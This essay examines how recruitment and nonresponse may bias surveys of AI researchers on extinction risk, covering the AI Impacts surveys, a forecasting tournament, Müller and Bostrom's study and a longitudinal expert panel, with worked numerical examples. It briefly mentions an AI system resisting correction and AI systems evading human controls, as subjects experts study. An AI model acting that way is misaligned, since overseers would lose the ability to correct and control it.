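The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. The organisers recruited specialists by contacting groups working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They then screened the people who came forward for expertise. The specialists were therefore volunteers, and people who volunteer to spend several months debating existential risks are unlikely to be typical of their professions.

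The organisers reported that about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many people in it regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers. Attending a meetup doesn't show strong involvement in the movement, and the 42% covers specialists in every subject, so the share among the AI experts may have been higher or lower.

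Those ties might explain the gap between the AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the 42% of AI experts with such ties all gave high estimates, and the other 58% thought exactly like superforecasters, the experts' median would fall at the 86th percentile of the superforecaster-like group (50/58). In a group with a wide spread of opinion, that could easily be several times the group's median. The case is unrealistic, but it shows that an eightfold gap doesn't require most of the experts to disagree with the superforecasters. Separate medians for experts who had and had not attended a meetup would show how much of the gap remains among those who had not.

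AI Impacts had a more basic, though tentative, worry about whether the experts were experts. In May 2022 the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI Impacts staff member, to take part as an AI expert, although he was not one. This is a single invitation, and AI Impacts runs a survey that competes for the same press coverage. But the screening missed at least one doubtful invitation, and in a group of a few dozen people, a handful of mistakes can shift the median.

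The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, recruited far more systematically for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. The institute first defined its population as the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Murphy and colleagues then built lists for four communities. They drew computer scientists from citation rankings and top-rated conference papers, economists from citation rankings and specialist meetings, industry staff from credits on leading AI models and from well-funded companies, and policy people from influential institutes. Invitees could also recommend others, which added 172 invitations. Anyone recommended had to fit one of the other categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates).

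The lists grew to 4,013 names, and 339 experts completed at least one survey. Of the people listed as policy experts, 10.9% took part, compared with 3.5% of those listed under industry. Invitees and respondents had similar experience and citation counts. However, people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, and staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

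The figures for effective altruism are the closest anyone has come to measuring the response ratio that Christiano and lilly guessed at. People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to end up on the panel ((0.28/0.72) / (0.14/0.86) = 2.4). The definition of ties was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. By the same calculation, laboratory staff were only 0.4 times as likely as everyone else to take part. The 2.4 ratio doesn't carry over directly to ESPAI, because joining a panel for years at $2,000 a year is a different decision from answering one email, and because some of the respondents came from later additions to the lists.

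A response ratio of 2.4 for an affiliation still means a smaller ratio for an opinion. Suppose 60% of people with these ties and 30% of the others give at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome (both figures are invented). Then 34.2% of the invitees hold this opinion, compared with 38.4% of the panel, so the response ratio for the opinion is 1.2. This is within the range of 1/1.5 to 1.5 suggested earlier for ESPAI.

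Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by raking, which adjusts the weights one trait at a time, repeatedly, until the sample matches the target on all of them. This cut the weight of people tied to effective altruism to 12% and raised that of laboratory staff to 16%, and the headline results barely changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but laboratory staff made up 8% of the 339 people in the sample, or about 27 people. The correction works only if these employees, who had time for a monthly survey, think like their colleagues who did not.

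The panel's four communities disagreed surprisingly little. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when about 5% would be by chance alone. On this evidence, a survey of economists and a survey of AI engineers would give much the same forecasts of AI progress. But groups of around 70 are too small to reveal modest differences, and the first three waves covered subjects such as benchmarks, investment and the use of AI at work. They did not include extinction, the question that divided the tournament's groups.

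Experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts in the latest wave, from April and May 2026. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms a top professional at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. On software tasks that take a person eight hours, the superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the panel's first waves, superforecasters had tended to expect slightly less progress than the experts.

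### The frames side by side

| Frame | Invited | Answered | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues (ESPAI) | about 18,500 | 2,778 | October 2023 | 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes |
| AAAI Fellows (Etzioni) | 193 | 80 | March 2016 | 92.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never |
| US authors and speakers at 21 conferences (McClain and colleagues) | 7,933 | 1,013 | August to October 2024 | 56% expected a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
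| Safety and governance researchers (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | 135 | 75 | August 2020 | Median of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI |
| Specialists and superforecasters (the 2022 tournament) | No fixed list | 169 | June to October 2022 | Medians for extinction from AI by 2100: 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Four expert communities (Murphy and colleagues) | 4,013 listed | 339 | Since June 2025 | 57.5% expected a positive effect on the US over 20 years (2026 wave) |

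The results can't be ranked from calm to worried. Etzioni asked for a date, Pew asked about benefits on balance, and the others asked for the probability of disasters, which they defined differently. One person could answer "more than 25 years", "somewhat positive" and "10%" without contradiction.

Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute's longitudinal panel asked nearly the same question, about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years. Although their experts came from very different lists, almost the same share expected a positive effect, 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% in the institute's. Among the public, the shares were 17% and 42%. Some of this gap may come from the two years between the surveys and from their different answer options, but recruitment also differed. Pew recruits its public panel from randomly chosen home addresses, while the institute recruited people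 who had already worked hard on its earlier online studies. The institute weighted its public sample by age, gender, race, income, education and party, none of which measures how comfortable a person is with technology.

### Better informed, or worried to begin with?

The hardest choice is whether people who study AI risk should count as the relevant experts or as an interested party.

One argument for counting AI safety researchers as experts on AI risk is that other AI researchers have never had to study the subject. A person can spend a career improving image recognition without considering how a system with its own goals might resist correction, much as an engine designer may know little about the climate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey designed to explain why prominent researchers' estimates of existential risk range from effectively zero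 to 99%, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with them. If so, a survey of conference authors partly records the first impressions of people who have thought little about the risks.

The argument against treating safety researchers as the experts is that few people devote their careers to preventing a disaster they consider impossible. Astral Codex Ten described the respondents to the 2020 survey as people already concerned about AI, and expected their estimates to be higher for that reason. The formula for the response ratio can show how strong this effect could be, with k now standing for the ratio of entry into the field. Suppose 10% of young computer scientists are worried about AI, and the worried are 20 times as likely as the rest to go into safety research. Then 69% of new safety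 researchers are already worried when they enter the field. Even a 100% response rate would not reveal the problem, because the selection happened years before the survey.

People familiar with AI safety concepts may have become worried because they read the arguments, or may have read the arguments because they were already worried. A similar dispute exists about philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, while most other philosophers do not. Being persuaded before entering the field doesn't make someone wrong. A person who changed career at twenty because of a good argument, and still finds it good at forty, has acted reasonably. But a survey can't distinguish this person from someone who entered the field with a fear and never tested it.

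The most direct way to test whether safety researchers' high estimates of AI risk come from studying the subject, or from worried people choosing the field, would be to record people's views before they enter it. A team could ask a few thousand computer science students for their estimates, wait five years, and compare those who went into safety research with those who did not. If the entrants were already as worried as veteran researchers when first surveyed, research in the field would explain little of its high estimates. Studying the subject would be the better explanation if they started with estimates close to their classmates' and became more worried afterwards.

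Carlier, Clarke and Schuett collected somewhat similar data. 69% of their respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, so specialists do revise their views, and not always upwards. But the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so respondents could have lowered this probability just because they now thought another route was more likely. They also had to remember their earlier views.

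Surveys of current AI risk researchers also miss people who have left the field. Someone who studies the risk for three years and decides that it is small has a good reason to find another job. If people who leave are much less worried than people who stay, these surveys overstate how worried people become after studying the subject. Bensinger invited people who had recently left OpenAI, but they may well have kept working on the same problems. Tracing former safety researchers through old staff pages would take little work. Asking why they left would matter as much as asking for their risk estimates, since people also leave because of pay, exhaustion or despair.

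Forecasting records are a third possible way to identify experts. The tournament's two groups were nearly tied in accuracy, but that result compares specialists with generalists, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Settling it would require comparing worried and unworried people who know the technology equally well, on questions where their theories lead to different predictions, such as how often AI systems will evade human controls.

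The choice to enter a field can also make a group of experts too calm. Anyone who believes advanced AI might kill everyone has a reason to turn down a job building it, and those who accept have a salary and a reputation that depend on the work being worthwhile. If 30% of qualified people are worried and the worried are half as likely to take such jobs, only 18% of the people building AI will be worried. Pew's figures fit this, though weakly. Experts at private companies were more positive about AI's effects than those at universities (63% against 55%), and 39% of them had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of the academics. Inside knowledge could produce the same pattern. Some people also join AI companies to make the technology safer, which would reduce the effect, and the longitudinal panel found no consistent difference between industry staff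 and the other groups.

People's prior views on AI risk almost certainly affect whether they become safety researchers or build AI systems for a living, and nobody has measured this effect in either group. A high risk estimate from safety researchers is therefore good evidence of what people who have thought hard about the problem believe, but weaker evidence that thinking hard about it leads to that belief. The same caution applies to a low estimate from people who build AI systems.

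### From a written population to separate results

A team should define its target population in one sentence before it looks at any list of potential respondents, for example "people in the United States who spent most of their working time in 2026 training or testing large AI models". "AI experts" is too vague for anyone to say later who was missing. The definition should follow from the survey's purpose. People who train models are well placed to judge how fast capabilities are growing, safety researchers to judge how control methods fail, and policy specialists to judge what a regulator could enforce.

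The next step is to choose a sampling frame that fits the sentence. A list of conference authors would be a poor frame for this example, because it includes theorists who don't train models and omits company engineers who haven't published. Staff lists and the credits on model releases would fit better. If no single list is good enough, the team can combine several, as the longitudinal panel did, and record which list each person came from. When that panel added names to get more participants, it kept its original lists as the target for weighting, so that the additions would not change the population it was meant to represent. Screening questions also help. Pew began with two, about the person's work and country of residence, and excluded 29 people based on the answers.

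Results should then appear separately for each subgroup, with the number of people invited and the number who answered, before any combined figure. A combined figure always depends on how much weight each group gets. In the longitudinal panel, policy specialists are 35% of the participants, but Murphy and colleagues give each of the four communities a quarter of the weight. Equal weights and weights proportional to the size of each profession are both defensible, but the team should choose between them before it sees the answers. Some subgroups will be too small to report separately. McClain and colleagues had too few experts from government and nonprofit organisations, so they counted those answers in the totals and explained why there was no separate breakdown.

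## Inviting people and checking who answered

Once a team has listed its experts, each of them decides whether to take part, and their reasons matter more than how many agree. Having fifteen minutes free probably has little to do with a person's views on extinction, but being worried about the subject, or tired of hearing about it, is related to those views.

### Why people accept

According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), people respond when they conclude that the rewards outweigh the drawbacks, though the decision can also be emotional or close to random. In *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, Singer reports that people willing to take part told interviewers they wanted their opinions heard, wanted to help the research or found the topic interesting. People who want their opinions heard must already have opinions, so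 that reason favours people with a settled view.

A survey's topic can affect who reads the invitation. Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites evidence that recipients' interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influences whether they open the message or delete it.

Survey researchers explain such effects with leverage-salience theory. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, length, sender or payment, makes a given person more or less likely to take part (its leverage), and its effect is stronger when the invitation makes it prominent (its salience). The theory predicts that nonresponse will bias the results if people decide partly on the basis of the topic. Groves, Presser and Dipko tested this in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), an experiment with five survey topics, samples from five populations and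 two payment conditions. They chose populations with known attributes related to the topics, which gave them some indication, missing in an ordinary survey, of how interested the people who refused were likely to be. They predicted that people would cooperate more readily when the topic interested them, that payment would narrow the gap between interested and uninterested people, and that this gap would distort the survey's main results.

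The link between interest and cooperation has held up well. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites the experiment, among other research, for the argument that interest makes people more likely to take part. Marcus et al. (2007), in *Compensating for Low Topic Interest*, found a similar pattern when they sent web survey requests to 2,152 owners of personal websites. Surveys on topics of high interest to the owners drew considerably more responses, as did shorter surveys.

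Researchers with a strong interest in AI risk may be worried about it or dismissive of it. Suppose 20% of researchers are firmly worried, 20% are firmly dismissive and 60% are indifferent, and those with firm views are twice as likely to answer. The worried and the dismissive then each make up 29% of respondents. The median hardly moves, but the survey overstates the share in each group by about nine points.

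*Science and survey management*, a paper from Statistics Canada, notes that larger payments may help recruit people who aren't interested in the topic. But money is a weaker tool with scientists. As Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation*, report from earlier research, it has less effect on highly educated people, some public institutions forbid their staff to accept it, and a small sum can seem insulting. (AI Impacts ran its own payment trial for ESPAI.)

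Trust in the sender, or at least goodwill towards it, may have a much larger effect. For a 2024 survey about COVID-19 policies, Chen and colleagues invited both members of a standing panel of American academic scientists and scientists who had not joined it. Depending on the wording of the invitation, 32% or 47% of the members answered, against 6% or 8% of the others. Members had already shown that they like answering surveys, so the gap can't all be due to trust. But they were about five times as likely to answer, a far larger difference than anyone has proposed for concern about AI.

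### What a response rate can tell

The evidence that a high response rate prevents bias is poor. The National Research Council reports that Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and their measures of bias. This fits the formula given earlier, in which a high nonresponse rate causes no bias if the people who didn't answer think like those who did.

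The National Research Council describes a comparison in which the Pew Research Center's usual five-day survey had a response rate of 25% and a slower, more rigorous version reached 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by four to eight points on the other seven. Doubling the response rate therefore changed little, although half the sample in the slower survey still hadn't answered.

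Selection bias can also differ between questions in the same survey. A sample of 2,700 AI researchers could accurately reflect when their colleagues expect a machine to write a bestselling novel but misrepresent how many fear extinction, if that fear affects who replies and forecasts about the novel don't.

Published response rates for panel surveys need extra care because they may cover only the last stage of recruitment. Chen and colleagues report response rates of 34% to 38% in three surveys of their panel, but only 7.7% of the scientists they had approached joined the panel. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate below 3% for each survey.

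The response rate still matters because a low rate leaves more room for bias. US government rules require agencies to analyse nonresponse bias when they expect a response rate below 80%, and all the surveys of AI experts described so far fall well below that.

### Naming the subject, or not

A survey team can try to keep the topic from influencing who answers by saying little about it in the invitation. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects response rates by randomly assigning scientists to invitations that gave no information about the topic, some (about 45 words) or a lot (about 90 words). For a survey about surveys, 44% answered when given no information, 33% when given some and 24% when given a lot. Among assistant professors, the rate fell from 40% to 16%. A survey on vaccines showed no significant differences, and in the COVID-19 survey slightly more people answered when given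 some information than when given none (10.6% against 7.9%). Chen and colleagues suggest that busy scientists don't want details about a subject that hardly concerns them, but like to know what to expect when the subject is contentious.

By that reasoning, a fuller description might attract more AI researchers to a survey about extinction, but it might also attract different ones. The experiments measured how many people answered each invitation, but a team worried about selection also needs to know whether the wording changed the mix of opinions.

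For a survey in October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences with the subject line "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks". They offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 120 people, or 1.5%, agreed to take part. In the same month, ESPAI invited people to a survey about progress in AI and had a response rate about ten times as high. The subject line may not be the only reason for the difference, because the email also said that the survey would close once a fixed number of people had taken part, which may have shut out many who would have answered later.

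The 120 experts rated 18 risks from AI as less likely and less harmful than a sample of US voters did, and a smaller share of them wanted to slow AI development, so they were not an obviously alarmed group. They may still have been more or less worried than AI researchers in general. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that especially concerned or especially unconcerned experts may have chosen to take part.

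People have a right to know what they are agreeing to, which limits how vague an invitation can be. A general description is acceptable as long as it is true. For a survey that is mostly about progress in AI, "progress in AI" is a fair description, but "computing habits" would not be. The details can go on a consent page before the first question. Chen and colleagues put their consent form on the first page and treated a click to begin as consent, which they describe as a widely accepted approach for minimal-risk online surveys.

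Splitting the information this way also has a statistical advantage, because a team can count the people who open the consent page and leave, but can't see why someone deleted an email. Suppose 3,300 people open the page, 3,000 continue, and 40% of those are concerned about extinction. The share among all 3,300 would be 36% if none of the 300 who left were concerned, and 45% if all of them were. The consent page can therefore have shifted the result by about five points at most. That limit doesn't cover people who recognised the organisers' names and guessed the topic from the email.

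### Four groups and one angry philosopher

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to four groups: the participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, the participants of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked them when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

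| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
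| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The first two groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and they responded at much higher rates. Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference to people knowing whom they were answering. The Greek members got the request through a mailing list, which probably also lowered their response rate. The AGI conference attendees had the highest response rate in the table, but they were also the group least like AI researchers in general, since people who attend such a conference are already committed to pursuing AGI.

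Uneven response rates affect the combined results. The AGI participants were 20% of the people invited but 42% of the respondents, and the overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs, eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome would be 25% instead of 31%, and that of an extremely bad one about 12% instead of 18%. But 26 Greek researchers would then carry nearly half the weight. It is better to read the four groups separately, because together they don't form a meaningful population.

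Müller and Bostrom tried to limit selection bias by keeping the questionnaire short and avoiding terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated it with a particular camp. In their letter to the most cited authors, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also announced that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which gave anyone who found the idea of superintelligence silly a reason to stop reading.

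The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire was silly. He had published a critique of AI research, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972, and had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. He allowed Müller and Bostrom to publish his refusal, which is a clear case of an opinion causing nonresponse. No one can know how many others deleted the email for the same reason without saying so.

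To check whether nonrespondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom drew a random sample of 28 nonrespondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two highly cited authors gave 50% dates that averaged 25 years earlier than their group's median. The conference participant's date was 55 years later than the group's median but nine years earlier than its mean. Those two figures imply different dates for the same person, 2103 and 2083, so one must be wrong. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that nonrespondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

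Three answers are weak evidence about the rest of the nonrespondents. Even if 70% of nonrespondents would have given later dates than their group's median, three people drawn at random would include at most one such person 22% of the time. These three were not a random sample either, because 25 of the 28 people contacted still refused or ignored the request. That 11% response rate was lower than the original survey's, and the follow-up reached only people who would give in to a personal email. It would probably miss those who, like Dreyfus, thought nobody should answer such a questionnaire. The comparison also covered only the dates, so it offers no evidence about whether nonrespondents saw less danger.

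When asked for the year by which such machines would be 90% likely, 28 respondents ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom excluded those replies from the averages, which made the published 90% date earlier than it would have been if they had counted everyone who answered.

### Checking who answered

The easiest check is to compare the respondents with the sampling frame on traits the team already knows for everyone, such as country, seniority, citations and type of employer. This can show whether professors or Europeans are missing, but not whether sceptical professors are. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in a large American survey of 1980, warns that matching on a few demographic traits doesn't make a sample representative in general. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the sample is representative, and a bad match matters only if the trait is related to opinions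 about AI. ESPAI has published its own checks.

Next, the team can compare early with late responders, on the assumption that people who answer only after a second reminder resemble people who never answer. Suppose the share concerned about extinction is 46% among people who reply to the first email, 40% among those who reply after one reminder, and 34% among those who reply after two. If the three groups are equal in size and together make up 15% of the people invited, the survey reports 40%. If everyone who never answered is like the last group, the true share among all those invited is about 35%. Finding no difference between the groups is mildly reassuring.

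This check assumes that late responders resemble people who never respond. But a late responder may have been on holiday, while Dreyfus would not have responded however many reminders he received. The check also needs late answers, which a survey loses if it closes once it has enough participants, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues had announced theirs would.

Following up with a random sample of nonrespondents is the strongest check, provided that most of them answer. The National Research Council calls a high response rate in such follow-ups critical and notes that the methods for getting one are expensive. Getting AI researchers to answer might take telephone calls, a request from someone they know, or a version with a single question. If a survey has a 15% response rate and the team then gets answers from 140 out of 200 randomly chosen nonrespondents, the share of the invited group it knows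 nothing about falls from 85% to about 26%. The 140 answers have a large margin of sampling error, about eight points, but they come from the people whose views were missing.

Reluctant participants may also give worse answers. For example, someone who has received five emails and a phone call may enter "5%" without much thought, just to stop the reminders. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008) wrote in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* that survey practitioners had worried about this question for at least four decades without answering it.

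The team should also ask respondents about their affiliations and how much they had thought about the subject before, then recompute the result without the most engaged. Suppose a fifth of the respondents had thought about AI risk a great deal, and 60% of them are concerned, against 35% of the others. The survey reports 40%, and without the engaged group it would report 35%. A much larger drop would have meant that the survey's result depended heavily on a small group. The lower number is not a corrected estimate, because the population also includes people who have thought hard about AI risk, and the team doesn't know how many. If they are a tenth of the population, the right figure is 37.5%. And if thinking about the subject is what made them worried, leaving them out discards the best-informed answers.

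A sharper test is to include a question whose answer in the population is already known. The National Research Council gives an example from Belgium, where a national health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which had a 96.5% response rate. There is no census of AI researchers' opinions, but the names of those who sign open letters on AI risk are public. A team could match those names against its sampling frame and ask respondents whether they had signed. If 4% of the frame signed and 6% of respondents say they did, signatories were about 1.5 times as likely as others to take part.

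That would give a measured response ratio for something close to the opinion in question, which traits such as country or seniority cannot provide. But people who sign letters may be more willing to agree to any request, including a survey, so the ratio could reflect helpfulness more than worry. Some respondents will also misremember what they signed, so the difference between 4% and 6% would come partly from errors in their answers.

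Finally, the team should compute the tipping ratio for every majority it wants to report and compare it with the response ratios from the other checks. If the opinion follows the same pattern, a measured ratio of 1.5 is enough to overturn a majority with a tipping ratio of 1.04, but not one with a tipping ratio of 2.1.

### What weighting corrects

When comparing respondents with the frame shows that a group is underrepresented, the usual remedy is weighting. Suppose 60% of the people on the list are academics and 40% work in industry, but of the 2,000 who respond, 1,500 (75%) are academics and 500 work in industry. If 45% of the academic respondents (675) and 30% of the industry respondents (150) are concerned about extinction, the unweighted total is 825 people, or 41%.

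The team corrects this imbalance by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the frame divided by its share of the respondents. Each academic counts as 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 of a person and each industry researcher as 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. The 675 concerned academics count as 540 and the 150 concerned industry researchers as 240, for a total of 780 out of 2,000, or 39%. Weighting slightly reduces precision because some answers count twice as much as others. The 2,000 weighted answers have the same sampling error as about 1,790 unweighted ones.

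A change of two points is the right size when weighting corrects for the underrepresentation of one group with somewhat different views. Weighting works when the people who answer in each group resemble the people in that group who don't. In the American National Household Education Survey of 2005, women were more likely than men to answer questions about adult education, and weighting by sex corrected for this.

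Weighting can't remove the bias when people's opinions affect whether they respond, because the respondents in each group then don't represent that group. Suppose that among both academics and industry researchers, concerned people are 1.5 times as likely to answer as unconcerned people. The true shares of concerned people are then 35% among academics, 22% among industry researchers and 30% overall. The unweighted survey overstates the overall share by 11 points, and giving industry researchers more weight only reduces the error to nine points.

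Weighting can even make the estimate worse. Suppose academics answer regardless of their views, but concerned people in industry are only about half as likely to respond as their colleagues, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. The true share of concerned people would then be 45% in industry, the same as among academics, and therefore 45% overall. The unweighted estimate of 41% would be four points too low, and weighting would lower it further, to 39%.

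This has happened in surveys of volunteering. The National Research Council reports that people who volunteer also answer surveys at higher rates. Surveys with lower response rates therefore usually contain a larger share of volunteers, and falling response rates have probably hidden a decline in volunteering in the United States. The difference in response rates also appears within demographic groups, so conventional weighting can't remove it.

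The solution is to weight on something more closely related to the opinion, but even that may not correct much of the bias. In the open letter example, signatories make up 4% of the frame and 6% of the respondents. If 90% of the signatories who responded and 37% of the other respondents are concerned, the survey's overall figure is 40%. Weighting the signatories back to 4% lowers it only to 39%, because most of the concerned respondents didn't sign the letter.

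## The AI Impacts surveys: did concern about AI decide who answered?

AI Impacts has published enough about how it recruited for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) for outsiders to try many of these checks. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to answer. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024), thinks this is unlikely to explain the results. The October 2023 round is the best documented.

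### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%, which implies a full list of about 21,800.

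| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at the six venues | about 21,800 | |
| Team found an email address | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | about 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Reached the end | about 2,640 | 95% |

The number of people who opened the survey is an estimate, based on AI Impacts' statement that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Most of the people who didn't respond, about 15,200 with working addresses, never opened the survey, and nobody recorded why.

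The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also sent an announcement beforehand and many reminders. After pilots with and without payment, it paid about 2,000 people $50 each for completing the survey. The payment should have helped bring in researchers with little interest in the subject.

But the invitation email gave the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so anyone who knew AI Impacts or followed a link could still guess that the survey would cover catastrophic risk.

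### The people who opened it and left

Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025 that very few people gave up partway through the survey. This was a reply to critics who suspect that unconcerned researchers quit in disgust on seeing questions about human extinction. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one, which asked when machines could replace AI researchers. If the least concerned 5% had left before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%.

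Her calculation starts with people who answered at least one question, so it leaves out the roughly 492 who opened the survey and answered nothing. Only the last of the three pages they could have seen mentioned extinction, so many probably left without reaching it. But if all 492 were unconcerned, a reported share of 40% giving at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome would fall to 34% of everyone who opened the survey (0.40 × 2,778 / 3,270).

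The same assumption affects the 5% median more. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or more. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If another 492 people had responded and all answered less than 5%, that share would fall to 49% and the median to just below 5%. This is a worst case, and the median would return to 5% if a few dozen of the 492 answered 5% or more. Still, the margin is narrower than the FAQ's calculation suggests.

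Dropping out was a bigger problem in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. Of the 738 people who took part, 559 answered the question about the overall impact of advanced AI, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Among those who answered, the share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. But if everybody who didn't answer was unconcerned, the shares among all participants were 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, so concern didn't fall. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely to be concerned as those who did, the fall was about five points instead of ten. Researchers may well have become calmer in the year ChatGPT came out, but some of the fall could be because fewer bored or irritated people quit the survey early in 2023.

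### An organisation with a known interest

The larger worry is about the people who never opened the email. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out that ESPAI comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. Researchers who recognise AI Impacts might therefore decide whether to answer based on what they think of its concerns. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues work in science and technology studies at University College London and have run a rival survey.

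One of Grace's several replies is that AI Impacts has tried different logos and affiliations on its invitations and got similar response rates. But the mix of respondents could still have changed. If a logo attracted a hundred worried researchers and put off a hundred unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same. AI Impacts could check for this by comparing survey answers across the different versions of the invitation.

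Where respondents studied provides a better argument against the idea that recognizing AI Impacts produced the high estimates. AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, so researchers with American degrees are presumably more likely to have heard of it than researchers with Asian ones, and should have given higher estimates if recognition were the cause. But the median was at least 5% in every group AI Impacts checked, and medians were higher among people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia. Other differences between the countries could hide an effect of recognition, but they would have to be large enough to reverse it.

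AI Impacts invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both 2016 and 2022, so some of those invited in 2022 had probably heard of the survey or taken it before. In 2023 it added four venues, which provided another check by bringing in thousands of people who were less likely to know the survey. Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the new and old venues held similar opinions.

The closest thing to an outside test is less favorable to AI Impacts. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences a very similar question about the overall impact of advanced AI. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (20%) took part. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges this difference. It is possible that researchers at these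 conferences became less worried by 2019 and then more worried again by 2022, but that is not the obvious reading.

Selection could explain the gap. In the 2023 data, 42% of respondents answered below 5%. For the true median to fall below 5%, people who would answer 5% or more would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest (0.58/0.42), which is a plausible ratio. But the two surveys also differed in the questions around this one, and Zhang's sample could have been skewed towards people less worried about AI. A good test would be for both teams to send the same questionnaire to random halves of the same list.

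Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts might shade its results to suit donors who worry about AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce it on purpose. Outsiders can't check her motives, but the list of venues, the questions and the answers are public. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used these data to compare researchers with AI models. Among the 1,321 researchers who saw the most general extinction question, he found a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

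With answers this spread out, a few high ones can raise the mean considerably. At least one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more, and this group alone contributes at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. If the most alarmed people were especially eager to reply, the mean would be the figure most affected.

### Committed specialists and everyone else

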